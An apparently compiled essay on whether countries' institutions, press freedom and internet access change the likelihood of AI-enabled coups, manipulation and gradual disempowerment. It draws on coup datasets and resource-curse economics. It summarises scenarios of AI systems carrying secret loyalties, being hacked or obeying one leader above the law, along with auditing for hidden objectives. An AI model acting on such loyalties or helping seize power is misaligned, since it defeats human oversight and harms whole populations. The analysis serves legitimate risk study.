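# Do a Society's Institutions, Press and Connectivity Change Which AI Catastrophes Are Plausible There?

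## What it means for an AI threat model to depend on the society

In AI safety research, a threat model is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what capabilities and against what obstacles. Two families of threat model are about politics. One covers AI-enabled manipulation, the use of AI to change what people believe or do by deception or by persuasion at scale. The other covers AI-enabled seizures of power. Most of these accounts describe an attacker, an AI system and a target population but name no country, which leaves open whether the threat would unfold the same way in Norway as in Niger. Political scientists who study coups or propaganda would rarely leave out the country, since it is usually the first thing they need to know.

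In December 2025 an AI-generated video announced a military coup in France. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025) reports that the video drew more than 12 million views and alarmed foreign leaders, and that Meta, which owns Facebook, at first refused to remove it. President Emmanuel Macron complained in public, and the French state continued to function. A few weeks earlier Guinea-Bissau, in West Africa, had gone through a real coup around its November general election (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). Had someone posted a similar video about Guinea-Bissau that week, the outcome might well have been different. More of the people who saw it would have believed it, and officers deciding whom to obey might have acted on it. A correction would have needed a newsroom that people trusted and that could still publish. But a smaller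 share of the population would have been online to see the video.

Conditioning a threat model on a society means making the estimated likelihood or severity of a pathway depend on features of that society. A pathway is one sequence of steps by which AI could lead to a catastrophe. A fake video, for example, could be a step in a pathway but is not itself a catastrophe.

The catastrophe at issue is usually power concentration, in which a very small group gains control over a state or the world that others can no longer contest. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, split the extreme form into three parts. AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by a careers-advice organisation, describes several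 pathways to that end. In an automated military coup, someone who controls enough military AI uses it to take over the state. That control could come from systems built to obey an official above the law, from a loyalty that a developer hid inside the system, or from hacking. A coup in general is an illegal attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. (A leader already in office who seizes unchecked power is carrying out an executive coup, which has different obstacles.)

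### Three resilience factors and how to measure them

A resilience factor is a feature of a society that may make a pathway harder to complete or its damage easier to repair. Institutional strength is how far courts, legislatures, civil services and armed forces can and do constrain those who hold power. Press freedom is how far news media can report without state control, punishment or capture by owners. Connectivity is how many people have internet access and use it, including for AI services. Each of these three factors has at least one widely used measure, but none fits its concept exactly.

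The usual source for data on institutions is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with legislative and judicial checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). The index relies mostly on expert judgement. V-Dem says that five or more country experts typically rate each indicator, and it publishes the scores with ranges of uncertainty.

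Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranks press freedom in 180 countries and territories every year. According to a release on the site of the American broadcaster WBOC (2026), each score averages five equally weighted indicators, rated from 0 to 100: political context, legal framework, economic context, sociocultural context and security. In the 2026 edition, RSF (2026) placed more than half the world's countries in its "difficult" or "very serious" categories, for the first time in the index's 25 years.

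The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, measures connectivity in the narrow sense by estimating what share of each country's people use the internet. Freedom on the Net, by the American organisation Freedom House, uses a wider measure. It scores countries from 0 to 100 on 21 questions, with up to 25 points for access, 35 for limits on content and 40 for users' rights.

The table compares four countries. The press ranks come from InPublishing (2026), a trade magazine, and GIJN (2026), a network of investigative journalists. The internet scores come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

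| Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 (0–1) | Press freedom rank, 2026 (of 180) | Freedom on the Net, 2025 edition (0–100) | Access part of that score (0–25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 0.84 | 3 | 91 | 25 |
| United States | 0.57 | 64 | 73 | 20 |
| Argentina | 0.52 | 98 | 71 | 20 |
| Russia | in the lowest tenth of countries | 172 | 17 | 10 |

Estonia and Russia are at opposite ends of every column, so comparing only those two could not show which factor matters. The United States and Argentina differ on the democracy index by an amount within the experts' uncertainty, but their press ranks are 34 places apart.

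Some of the agreement between columns comes from how the indices are built. The Liberal Democracy Index already includes freedom of expression and the media, so treating it and the press index as separate factors counts the press twice. V-Dem's Liberal Component Index is closer to institutional strength as defined above, because it leaves out elections and covers checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. On that index, Estonia scores 0.95, the United States 0.75 and Argentina 0.74. The press index also includes journalists' physical safety, so a war can lower a country's score even if officials censor no one.

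Freedom House's access score is only a rough stand-in for the ITU's figures, because countries lose points for state control over the network as well as for poor infrastructure. China, for example, gets 7 of 25 points despite having more than a billion internet users. The access score is also a poor guide to what people may do online. Kenya and the United Arab Emirates both score 14 on access, but Kenya gets 44 of 75 points on content and users' rights combined, while the Emirates gets 14.

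Of the two countries in the opening example, France has more complete data. It scores 0.80 on the Liberal Democracy Index and 76 on Freedom House's Freedom on the Net. Guinea-Bissau is in the lowest fifth on the Liberal Democracy Index, and Freedom on the Net does not cover it. Freedom House has since paused its work on 34 countries, and *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) covers only the remaining 38. Conditioning a threat model on the society may matter most for countries like Guinea-Bissau, which have the least data.

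### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have long had a vocabulary for the thought that the same shock does different damage in different places. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, brought it into the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They write:

Existential risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

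A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard. Exposure is where the two meet. They summarize the first two terms as "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die." In their example, an earthquake is a risk only where buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that size (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure).

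In the coup video example, the hazard is the clip and the tools that made it cheap to produce. Exposure is how many people the clip can reach and, perhaps more importantly, who they are, since reaching forty colonels matters more than reaching a million teenagers. Vulnerability is how ready those people are to believe the clip and act on it, and how long it takes for someone they trust to contradict it. On this reading, institutional strength and press freedom mostly affect vulnerability, while connectivity mostly affects exposure. Liu and colleagues also classify the internet under exposure, because shared global infrastructure creates new points of contact between hazards and existing weaknesses.

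Because the formula multiplies its three terms, the risk is zero if any term is zero, and halving one term halves the risk. But Liu and colleagues attach no units or scales to the terms, and the terms are not independent, since a government that cuts the network to stop a rumour changes both exposure and vulnerability. The formula is therefore best used for sorting questions. They also wrote it for humanity as a whole, so using it to compare countries such as Estonia and Guinea-Bissau goes beyond their paper, though it is a natural extension.

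They add an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Their example is a physics experiment that destroys the Earth's surroundings, where the quality of a society's courts would make no difference. An AI system able to overpower every government at once would be close to this extreme, whereas the harm from a fake news clip depends heavily on vulnerability and exposure. Much of the disagreement over conditioning is about where a given pathway falls between these two cases.

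Parts of the AI literature already separate a society's vulnerability to catastrophe from the event that triggers one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls a society vulnerable once an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and enough access to resources and permissions to escape human control. Whether it escapes depends on a catalyst, either misalignment or malfunction. But this kind of vulnerability depends on what people have handed over to AI, so a country with excellent newspapers could still be highly vulnerable.

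Liu and colleagues also warn of iatrogenesis, harm caused by the remedy itself. There has since been a small example in Mexico, where a law meant to reduce vulnerability to fakes was used to punish reporting. The state of San Luis Potosí had made it a crime to spread AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. Vesteinsson reports that in May 2026 authorities there used the law to detain two online journalists, apparently for covering a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

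### Likelihood, easiest pathway and spread

"Institutions matter for AI risk" can mean at least three things, and people often confuse them. For a society *s*, let *p*ᵢ(*s*) be the probability that someone completes pathway *i* there, and *d*ᵢ(*s*) the damage if they do. Expected harm is then the sum of *p*ᵢ(*s*) × *d*ᵢ(*s*) over all pathways. A universal threat model uses the same *p*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ for every society, while a conditioned one lets them vary with *s*, which can happen in three ways.

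- **Likelihood.** A factor changes *p*ᵢ for some pathway. 80,000 Hours makes a claim of this kind in saying that mature democracies almost never have coups.
- **Easiest pathway.** A factor changes which *p*ᵢ is largest, and so which route an attacker would choose.
- **Spread.** A factor changes *d*ᵢ: how many people the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

None of these implies the others. Suppose that in country A, a coup by officers with AI help has a 4% chance and a slow takeover by an elected leader has a 2% chance. In country B the chances are 2% and 1%, so both risks are half as large, but the coup is still the greater one. In country C the chances are 1% and 2%. A government there that copied A's defences would spend most of its effort guarding against officers, even though an elected leader is the greater risk.

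Attackers also adapt. If strong courts and a loyal army close off one route, a determined attacker may take another, so a fall in one *p*ᵢ can raise another. A country's low coup rate is therefore good evidence about coups but weaker evidence about power concentration in general. Spread also needs a separate argument, because a free press might not stop a forged video from being released but could still cut the time it circulates from a week to an afternoon.

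The three claims need different evidence. Counts of coups across countries help show how likely an event is. To learn which pathway is easiest, researchers need to know what attackers considered and rejected, which attackers seldom write down. To study spread, researchers can compare the aftermaths of similar events in different places, but there are few such cases for AI so far.

### One factor, two directions

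Connectivity increases both exposure and resilience, because the network that brings a forgery to millions of people also brings it to the few who can show that it is forged. The French video spread on Facebook, and within about a week *Le Monde* had tracked down the person who made it.

Bangladesh has seen both effects within two years. A mass uprising removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. Her government had routinely cut connections during protests and did so again before it fell, which suggests that it thought an open network helped its opponents. Then in December 2025 rumours spread online that the country's two most prominent independent news outlets were pro-Indian, and mobs burned down their offices. Vesteinsson describes both events. In the second, connectivity helped to destroy part of the independent press, which is another resilience factor.

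Which effect is larger probably depends on who can shut off internet access, which the share of people online does not measure. In September 2025, Russian authorities listed services that providers should keep running during shutdowns, including state media and a state-owned messaging app. Where this works as intended, people still receive the government's messages during a shutdown but lose the means of checking them. Iran's government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days during the protests of January 2026, and from February cut off most of the population for about 88 more days.

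Use of AI services varies even more than internet access. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts it above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A pathway that depends on people trusting chatbots can affect a far larger share of the population in the high-use countries, but one that depends on a forged clip on Facebook doesn't require any local AI users.

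### Where the harm lands and where the AI comes from

An AI threat can involve several societies, but conditioning on "the society" assumes there is only one. The fake coup video targeted France and appeared on an American platform. News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video* reports that its maker was a 17-year-old from Burkina Faso who had learnt the techniques online. French institutions could limit the damage, but they had no power over the maker and, for a while, little over Meta.

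For more serious pathways, the frontier state matters as well as the affected country. A frontier state is a country that hosts developers of the most capable AI, which at present means the United States and China. The inputs to AI are also concentrated in a few companies. Stead and Hobbs say that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

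So *p*ᵢ should depend on two sets of conditions, those of the affected country and those of the frontier state. The weights differ by pathway. Whether a fake broadcast sets off a panic is mostly a matter of local conditions. A hidden loyalty is nearly the reverse case: someone plants it at the developer, and 80,000 Hours argues that outsiders might find it very hard to detect and that it could pass into later generations of systems, including military ones. A country that imported such a system could have model courts and a lively press and still be unable to find the problem. What would protect it is oversight in the place where the system was built. (Models whose weights anyone can download loosen the tie, since no frontier state can recall them.)

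The scores of the two frontier states therefore matter to other countries too. China is in the lowest tenth on the Liberal Democracy Index, and DW lists it among the countries where the press has never been free. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 between 2024 and 2025, and even the top of V-Dem's range for 2025, 0.62, is well below the earlier score. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The steepest American declines were in constraints on the executive, the rule of law, civil liberties and the media, the protections that an importing country would rely on.

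## Theoretical arguments for and against a universal threat model

Anyone trying to seize a state illegally needs other people's cooperation. Some soldiers have to take the key buildings, many more have to stay in their barracks, and civil servants have to keep working for whoever wins. Courts and constitutions restrain rulers largely because these people can refuse. If AI did their jobs and never refused, even a country with excellent institutions could lose most of the protection those institutions now provide, and a single threat model might be good enough for every country.

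*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), argues that a small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy, with AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. No AI system had reached that level when the report was written.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

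Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers, which can occur together: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty, where AI systems obey one person or small group above the law, can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a country's armed forces buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

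Secret loyalties can pass from a developer's own AI systems into military ones. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI developer is the most likely person to plant one, especially once AI has replaced most of the employees who might notice.

Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities nobody else has. If everyone had them, rival groups could keep each other in check. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A developer with a four-month lead would then be about as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a language model from about three years earlier.

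Davidson and colleagues say that none of this depends on strong assumptions about a state's political system, because someone could use advanced AI to seize power over a democracy or an autocracy. They add that backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on power by an elected government, can end in a coup only if the country was a democracy to begin with, though an autocrat could use the same techniques to tighten control. They designed their safeguards for democracies but expect many of the principles to apply more widely.

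This claim is weaker than saying every country runs the same risk. They accept that coups have been rare in mature democracies, and they list turmoil and weak accountability among the factors that make coups and backsliding more likely. But they argue that AI could open routes to power that don't depend on the usual weaknesses.

Even those routes have local preconditions. The report describes four ways of using military AI in a coup: exploiting a flawed command structure, planting secret loyalties, hacking the systems, and quickly building a new force in secret. The first three require the state to have already put autonomous weapons into its forces. The fourth requires AI that, at least at first, only a frontier developer or its government is likely to have. So a country with a human army and no frontier developer is hardly exposed to any of the four at home. It is still exposed to a coup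 elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues warn that whoever seized the leading AI country might go on to dominate the rest of the world. For most countries, then, the threat is universal mainly in the damage it could do, since the probability that a coup starts there can differ a great deal.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how replacing people with AI could shrink the difference between societies. Suppose a plot needs *n* people, each refuses independently with probability *q*, and any refusal stops it. The plot then succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

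As an illustration, suppose a single refusal stops a plot, and each person it needs refuses with probability 5% in a country with strong institutions and 2% in a country with weaker ones. If the plot needs 100 people, it succeeds 0.6% of the time in the first country and 13% in the second. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the figures rise to 60% and 82%. The risk in the weaker country falls from about 22 times that in the stronger one to 1.4 times.

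| People the plot needs | Succeeds if each refuses with probability 5% | Succeeds if each refuses with probability 2% | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 13.3% | 22.4 | 12.7 |
| 40 | 12.9% | 44.6% | 3.5 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 81.7% | 1.4 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 1.03 | 3.0 |

Going from 100 people to ten multiplies the risk by about 100 in the country with strong institutions, but by only about six in the weaker country. This fits Davidson and colleagues' emphasis on stable democracies, which have had little reason to worry about coups.

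But the gap between the countries in percentage points, shown in the last column, is larger with ten people than with 100, and it peaks at around 30. Expected harm depends on the probability itself, so by that measure the country matters more after AI has replaced most of the plotters than before. The gap closes only when AI has replaced nearly all of them. The model therefore supports a universal threat model when automation is almost complete, but much less strongly otherwise.

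Davidson and colleagues would probably answer that plotters don't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with very few troops. They cite the 60 troops who overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But those coups also relied on thousands of other soldiers not intervening, so the true *n* was much larger than ten. AI-controlled weapons can replace the attackers, but plotters without the consent of the rest of the army would still have to deter it with those weapons or disable its equipment by hacking.

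The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because soldiers influence each other. If 100 soldiers serve in ten units and every unit follows its commander, the plot depends on only ten decisions, and its odds are already 60% and 82% without any AI. Influence can also work against the plotters. Once one general refuses in public, many others may do the same, including some who would have joined the plot if asked alone.

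AI could create this kind of dependence where it did not exist before. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most of a country's military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The personnel are still humans who can refuse to take part, but they no longer make separate judgements because they all rely on the same advice. Press freedom might matter more here than it does in the model, since personnel who can check the advice against news they trust should be harder to fool.

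The model also assumes that the ten people who remain are typical of the original 100, but a ruler who can dispense with 90 people will keep the most loyal ten. Refusal rates would then fall in both countries, and the difference between them would probably shrink further than the table shows.

### Institutions earlier in the pathway

In the table, the AI systems never refuse orders, but developers can train AI to refuse. Copies of one model will tend to obey or refuse together, so 90 jobs done by copies of a single model add roughly one independent decision to the plot. If that model has a 90% chance of refusing illegal orders, the plot's chance of success falls from 60% to 6% in the country with strong institutions and from 82% to 8% in the other. If only the first country insists on such a model and the second buys one that always obeys, the chances are 6% and 82%. The second country's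 risk is then about 14 times as high, which restores most of the original gap.

The main reply to the case for universality is that institutions decide whether the army and civil service use AI at all, and whose orders developers build it to follow. By the time of a coup, it may be too late for a judge or a colonel to refuse to cooperate, but a legislature could have prevented the coup years earlier by banning the purchase of the AI or attaching conditions to it.

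Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend work this way. They recommend that developers train AI systems to follow the law, that armed forces buy from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want auditors to look for secret loyalties. How much access auditors get makes a difference. In an experiment that the report cites, teams who could study a model's training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team that could only question the model did not. A reluctant company may give auditors that access only if the law requires it.

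Their own scenarios also show institutions failing at this earlier stage. In one, a popular president announces that AI will replace staff throughout the executive branch and will put presidential directives first. The press protests and officials resign. The courts, under pressure from the president, allow the plan to proceed. A ruling against the plan would have ended the scenario, so the strength of the judiciary matters. But the case looks like an ordinary administrative dispute, even though it decides the country's future. Judges who would resist a military coup might still defer to a president about software, so a country's record of resisting such coups is only partial evidence that it is ready for this one.

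Contracts are another early check. Davidson and colleagues count it as an advantage that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But the government can put the supplier under heavy pressure, as in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Military competition and speed

The reply depends on institutions having time to act. Davidson and colleagues expect millions of AI systems doing research to advance military technology so quickly that a state that hesitates could fall behind its rivals. Warnings about coups may then sound theoretical next to a visible enemy. A war or the threat of one could also lead a government to deploy AI systems under emergency powers, with little legislative or public oversight. Courts that work well in normal times would then offer less protection than their reputation suggests.

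It would not be right, however, to treat competition as equal everywhere.

 

This pressure is far stronger in a country with a hostile neighbour and a large arms industry than in one with neither. The threat model should still depend on the society in this case, but through the country's security situation, which none of the three resilience factors measures.

Strong states might even automate sooner, because an effective civil service can buy, install and use AI faster than a disorganised one. Davidson and colleagues also point out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders enforce laws selectively against opponents. Old statutes that grant sweeping powers could therefore become dangerous without any change in the law.

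A company that outgrows its state is a harder test, because the government may no longer make the decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, so a customer who distrusts one can switch to another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability. The police and the army might then depend entirely on one company's AI, including for protection against that AI. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

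Ordinary competition law might be too slow to prevent this. Davidson and colleagues note that complex antitrust cases often take years, and that American law permits a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. They also mention a scenario in which a company legally buys control of most of a country's resources, though they don't judge how plausible it is.

Cotra favours two remedies. One would require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly do otherwise. An outside body would have to verify both. Keeping several companies evenly matched would also limit any one company's power, but Cotra worries that a tighter race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

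Both remedies need a state that can pass a law, staff an inspectorate and make a very rich company comply, all before the lead opens up. Cotra's argument therefore limits how long institutions have to act, but it doesn't refute the reply about them. As with secret loyalties, the frontier state's institutions matter most, since other countries could probably do little beyond refusing to buy.

In a comment on Cotra's article, a reader posting as Linch thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, with the executive branch controlling how developers train models and when they release them. The danger would then come from the head of state instead of a company's chief executive, and checks on the executive branch in the frontier state would again be central.

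### Losing control without a coup

Some pathways to catastrophe involve no plotters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more of the work in each. People now influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more.

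Their account of the state is close to the argument about coups. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the security forces and run the courts and offices. Even a totalitarian ruler needs staff for the secret police and has to consider the chance of an uprising. They say this need ties states to their people "regardless of their formal structures". If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, democracies and autocracies would both lose this tie to their people. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to tell them which laws to enact, how to draft them and what existing law means. Indices of democracy might be slow to reflect this change, because the formal institutions would still be there.

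Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions can't be relied on to correct unhealthy ones, because influence between the economy, culture and the state can do harm as easily as good, and a remedy in one can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI, it gains power over what they can say and read. If voters gain more power over the state, it becomes more responsive, but anyone who can use AI to change what voters want can also steer it more easily. So a feature that protects a country from an executive coup could make it more vulnerable to AI-enabled manipulation.

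How far this supports universality depends on how quickly institutions decay once rulers stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where the need for educated citizens helped turn autocracies into democracies over about two generations. If the reverse process is as slow, inherited institutions could matter for decades. Retired people in rich democracies are a partial counterexample, because states need little of their labour yet continue to pay them pensions, partly because they vote. That may work only while most voters still have jobs or expect a pension themselves, and nobody has seen a democracy in which almost no one's work is needed.

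*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives institutions a more direct role. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt disaster, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. A thought experiment set in 2040 combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, lost jobs and violations of rights. None would cause a collapse alone, but each makes the others worse. Surveillance, for instance, provokes resistance, which governments meet with more surveillance.

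On this account, AI can use up a society's resilience. Suppose that one country starts with 80 units of resilience and another with 50, that both lose five a year, and that either could collapse once it falls to 20. The first would reach that threshold in 12 years and the second in six, so a higher starting level delays the risk of collapse but does not remove it. A country that repaired five units a year would never reach the threshold, so its capacity for repair matters more in the long run than its initial score. Independent courts and newspapers contribute to that capacity by helping people notice damage and force someone to fix it.

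One country can protect itself in this way only up to a point. Kasirzadeh describes a global system whose parts depend on each other, and failures can spread across borders through markets, networks and military alliances. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes local recoveries, but the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work of managing gradual loss of control "downstream", in how societies integrate AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Countries differ widely on both. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If strikes, elections or new laws could interrupt that progress, a society would affect the pathway from the start as well as absorb its results.

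### The intelligence curse and the resource curse

Among the arguments about slow pathways, only the one about rulers who no longer need their people has a historical analogue that researchers have tested. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to build schools. Once AI can do most work, governments and companies everywhere could lose their reasons to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

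They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, whereas AI and robots could replace people in all three. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving.

One proposed indicator is where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil and Norway about 30%, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. But the source of revenue is not enough to predict the outcome. Norway and Congo depend on resources to nearly the same extent, yet Norway is among the world's richest countries and Congo is among the five poorest.

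Economists have tried to explain such differences. In an article from 2006, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, argue that natural resources slow growth only where institutions are poor. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between producing goods and grabbing a share of the income from resources. Institutional quality, λ, is the resource income that a producer receives relative to a grabber. At λ = 0 the grabbers take everything, and at λ = 1 nobody gains by specialising in grabbing. Everyone produces if λ is at least

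λ* = *R* / (*R* + *P*)

where *R* is income from resources and *P* is the total profit from production when all entrepreneurs produce. Above the threshold, more resources make the country richer. Below it, they draw so many people out of production that the country becomes poorer.

To test the idea, Mehlum and colleagues compared growth per person in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured institutional quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and resource abundance as the share of primary exports in national income. The estimated effect of resources on annual growth was −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality. At an institutional quality of 0.5, an extra ten percentage points of national income from resource exports was associated with annual growth about 0.7 percentage points lower. The estimated effect reached zero at an institutional quality of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries exceeded,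 including Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States.

That is evidence for conditioning, though the exact threshold is not very firm. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farm products, their coefficients imply a threshold of about 0.60. When they left out African countries, the interaction between resources and institutions weakened and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Their measure of institutions covers the rule of law, bureaucratic quality, corruption and the safety of investments and contracts, so an autocracy that treats investors well could score highly. Orihuela (2017), in *Institutions and place*, complains more broadly that economists who say "institutions matter" for the resource curse usually mean something too narrow.

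The outcome in that study is growth, but the fear about AI is that people will lose political power. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, looked at democracy instead. Most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. In another companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik discuss a "double resource curse", in which resources also make bad institutions worse. Both suggest that countries with weak institutions are most at risk from a sudden source of income that does not depend on their people.

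Institutions of this kind don't explain everything. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they see a threat to their hold on power. That threat could differ between two countries with equally low democracy scores, and AI-enabled policing might remove it in both.

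The equation for λ* also provides an argument for universality. The threshold is 0.1 if resource income is a ninth of production profits, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.9 if resource income is nine times as large. If income from AI came to far exceed the value of everything people produce, the threshold would approach 1, and only countries with almost perfect institutions would escape. Mehlum and colleagues had mines and oil fields in mind, so this extends their model well beyond its purpose. But it suggests that institutions could make a large difference while AI income is modest and much less once it dominates, in which case both sides could be right at different times.

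Norway's example is also limited as a guide to AI because oil funded the Norwegian state without replacing the civil servants, judges, journalists and voters who decided how to use the money. AI could replace many of the officials and reduce everyone else's bargaining power. Evidence from oil states therefore applies best while people still staff the institutions and can decide how much of that work to hand over to AI.

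AI income would also be distributed differently from oil. Drago and Laine expect it to go mainly to AI developers, the states where they are based, and the companies that supply chips, robots, raw materials and electricity. A country with none of these could lose income tax revenue as jobs disappear and have no AI profits to tax instead. Even a government that wanted to fund schools and pensions would have less money for them, and good domestic institutions could not make up the difference unless the frontier states shared their income.

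## What the statistics on coups and coup-proofing show

Nobody has measured how often soldiers refuse to join a plot, so the refusal rates in the example above were invented. But political scientists have counted coups for decades and studied what rulers do to prevent them. Their data show which societies have had coups and which defences worked when every soldier was human.

### Where coups happen

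Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) introduced the list that most statistical work on coups now uses. The list follows the definition of a coup given earlier but includes only overt attempts. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 attempt by Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure.

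Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier datasets and threw out about 800 alleged coups. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of these cases. Another 167 were mostly plots and rumours that never led to an open challenge. Governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression, so leaving plots out makes the count more reliable. But it also makes a country where nobody plotted look the same in the data as one where the secret police arrested every plotter.

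The final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

The regions differ far more in how many coup attempts they had than in how often attempts succeeded. A society's defences may still affect whether a coup would succeed. Officers choose when to try, and if they move only when the odds look decent, success rates will end up similar everywhere, even if the defences differ a lot.

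Powell and Thyne still update the list. They provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and said that substantial revisions would follow. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, counts more broadly and has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Of the other 880 events, 472 succeeded, which is again about half.

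Standard coup statistics are little help in studying regime changes guided by the incumbent, and this gap matters a great deal for AI. Powell and Thyne removed 52 executive coups because the leader in those cases already held office. Yet *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which covered more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, found that coups and transformations guided by the incumbent were the two most common ways for a regime to end.

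The best recent source on income and type of government is *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024). It uses Powell and Thyne's list up to September 2023, which has 491 coups in 97 countries, counting failed attempts. The average fell from 12 coups a year in the 1960s to about three a year in the 2010s, but there were 15 between 2020 and 2023, all but one of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The probability of having at least one coup averaged 28% for countries in the poorest fifth by income and less than 5% for those in the richest fifth.

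About 92% of the coups took place in autocracies, where 53% succeeded. Since about half of all coups succeeded, these figures imply a much lower success rate in democracies, perhaps one in eight, though rounding makes that estimate very rough. The 92% share doesn't by itself show that autocracies were at greater risk, because they outnumbered democracies for much of the period and would have had most of the coups even if both had been equally vulnerable.

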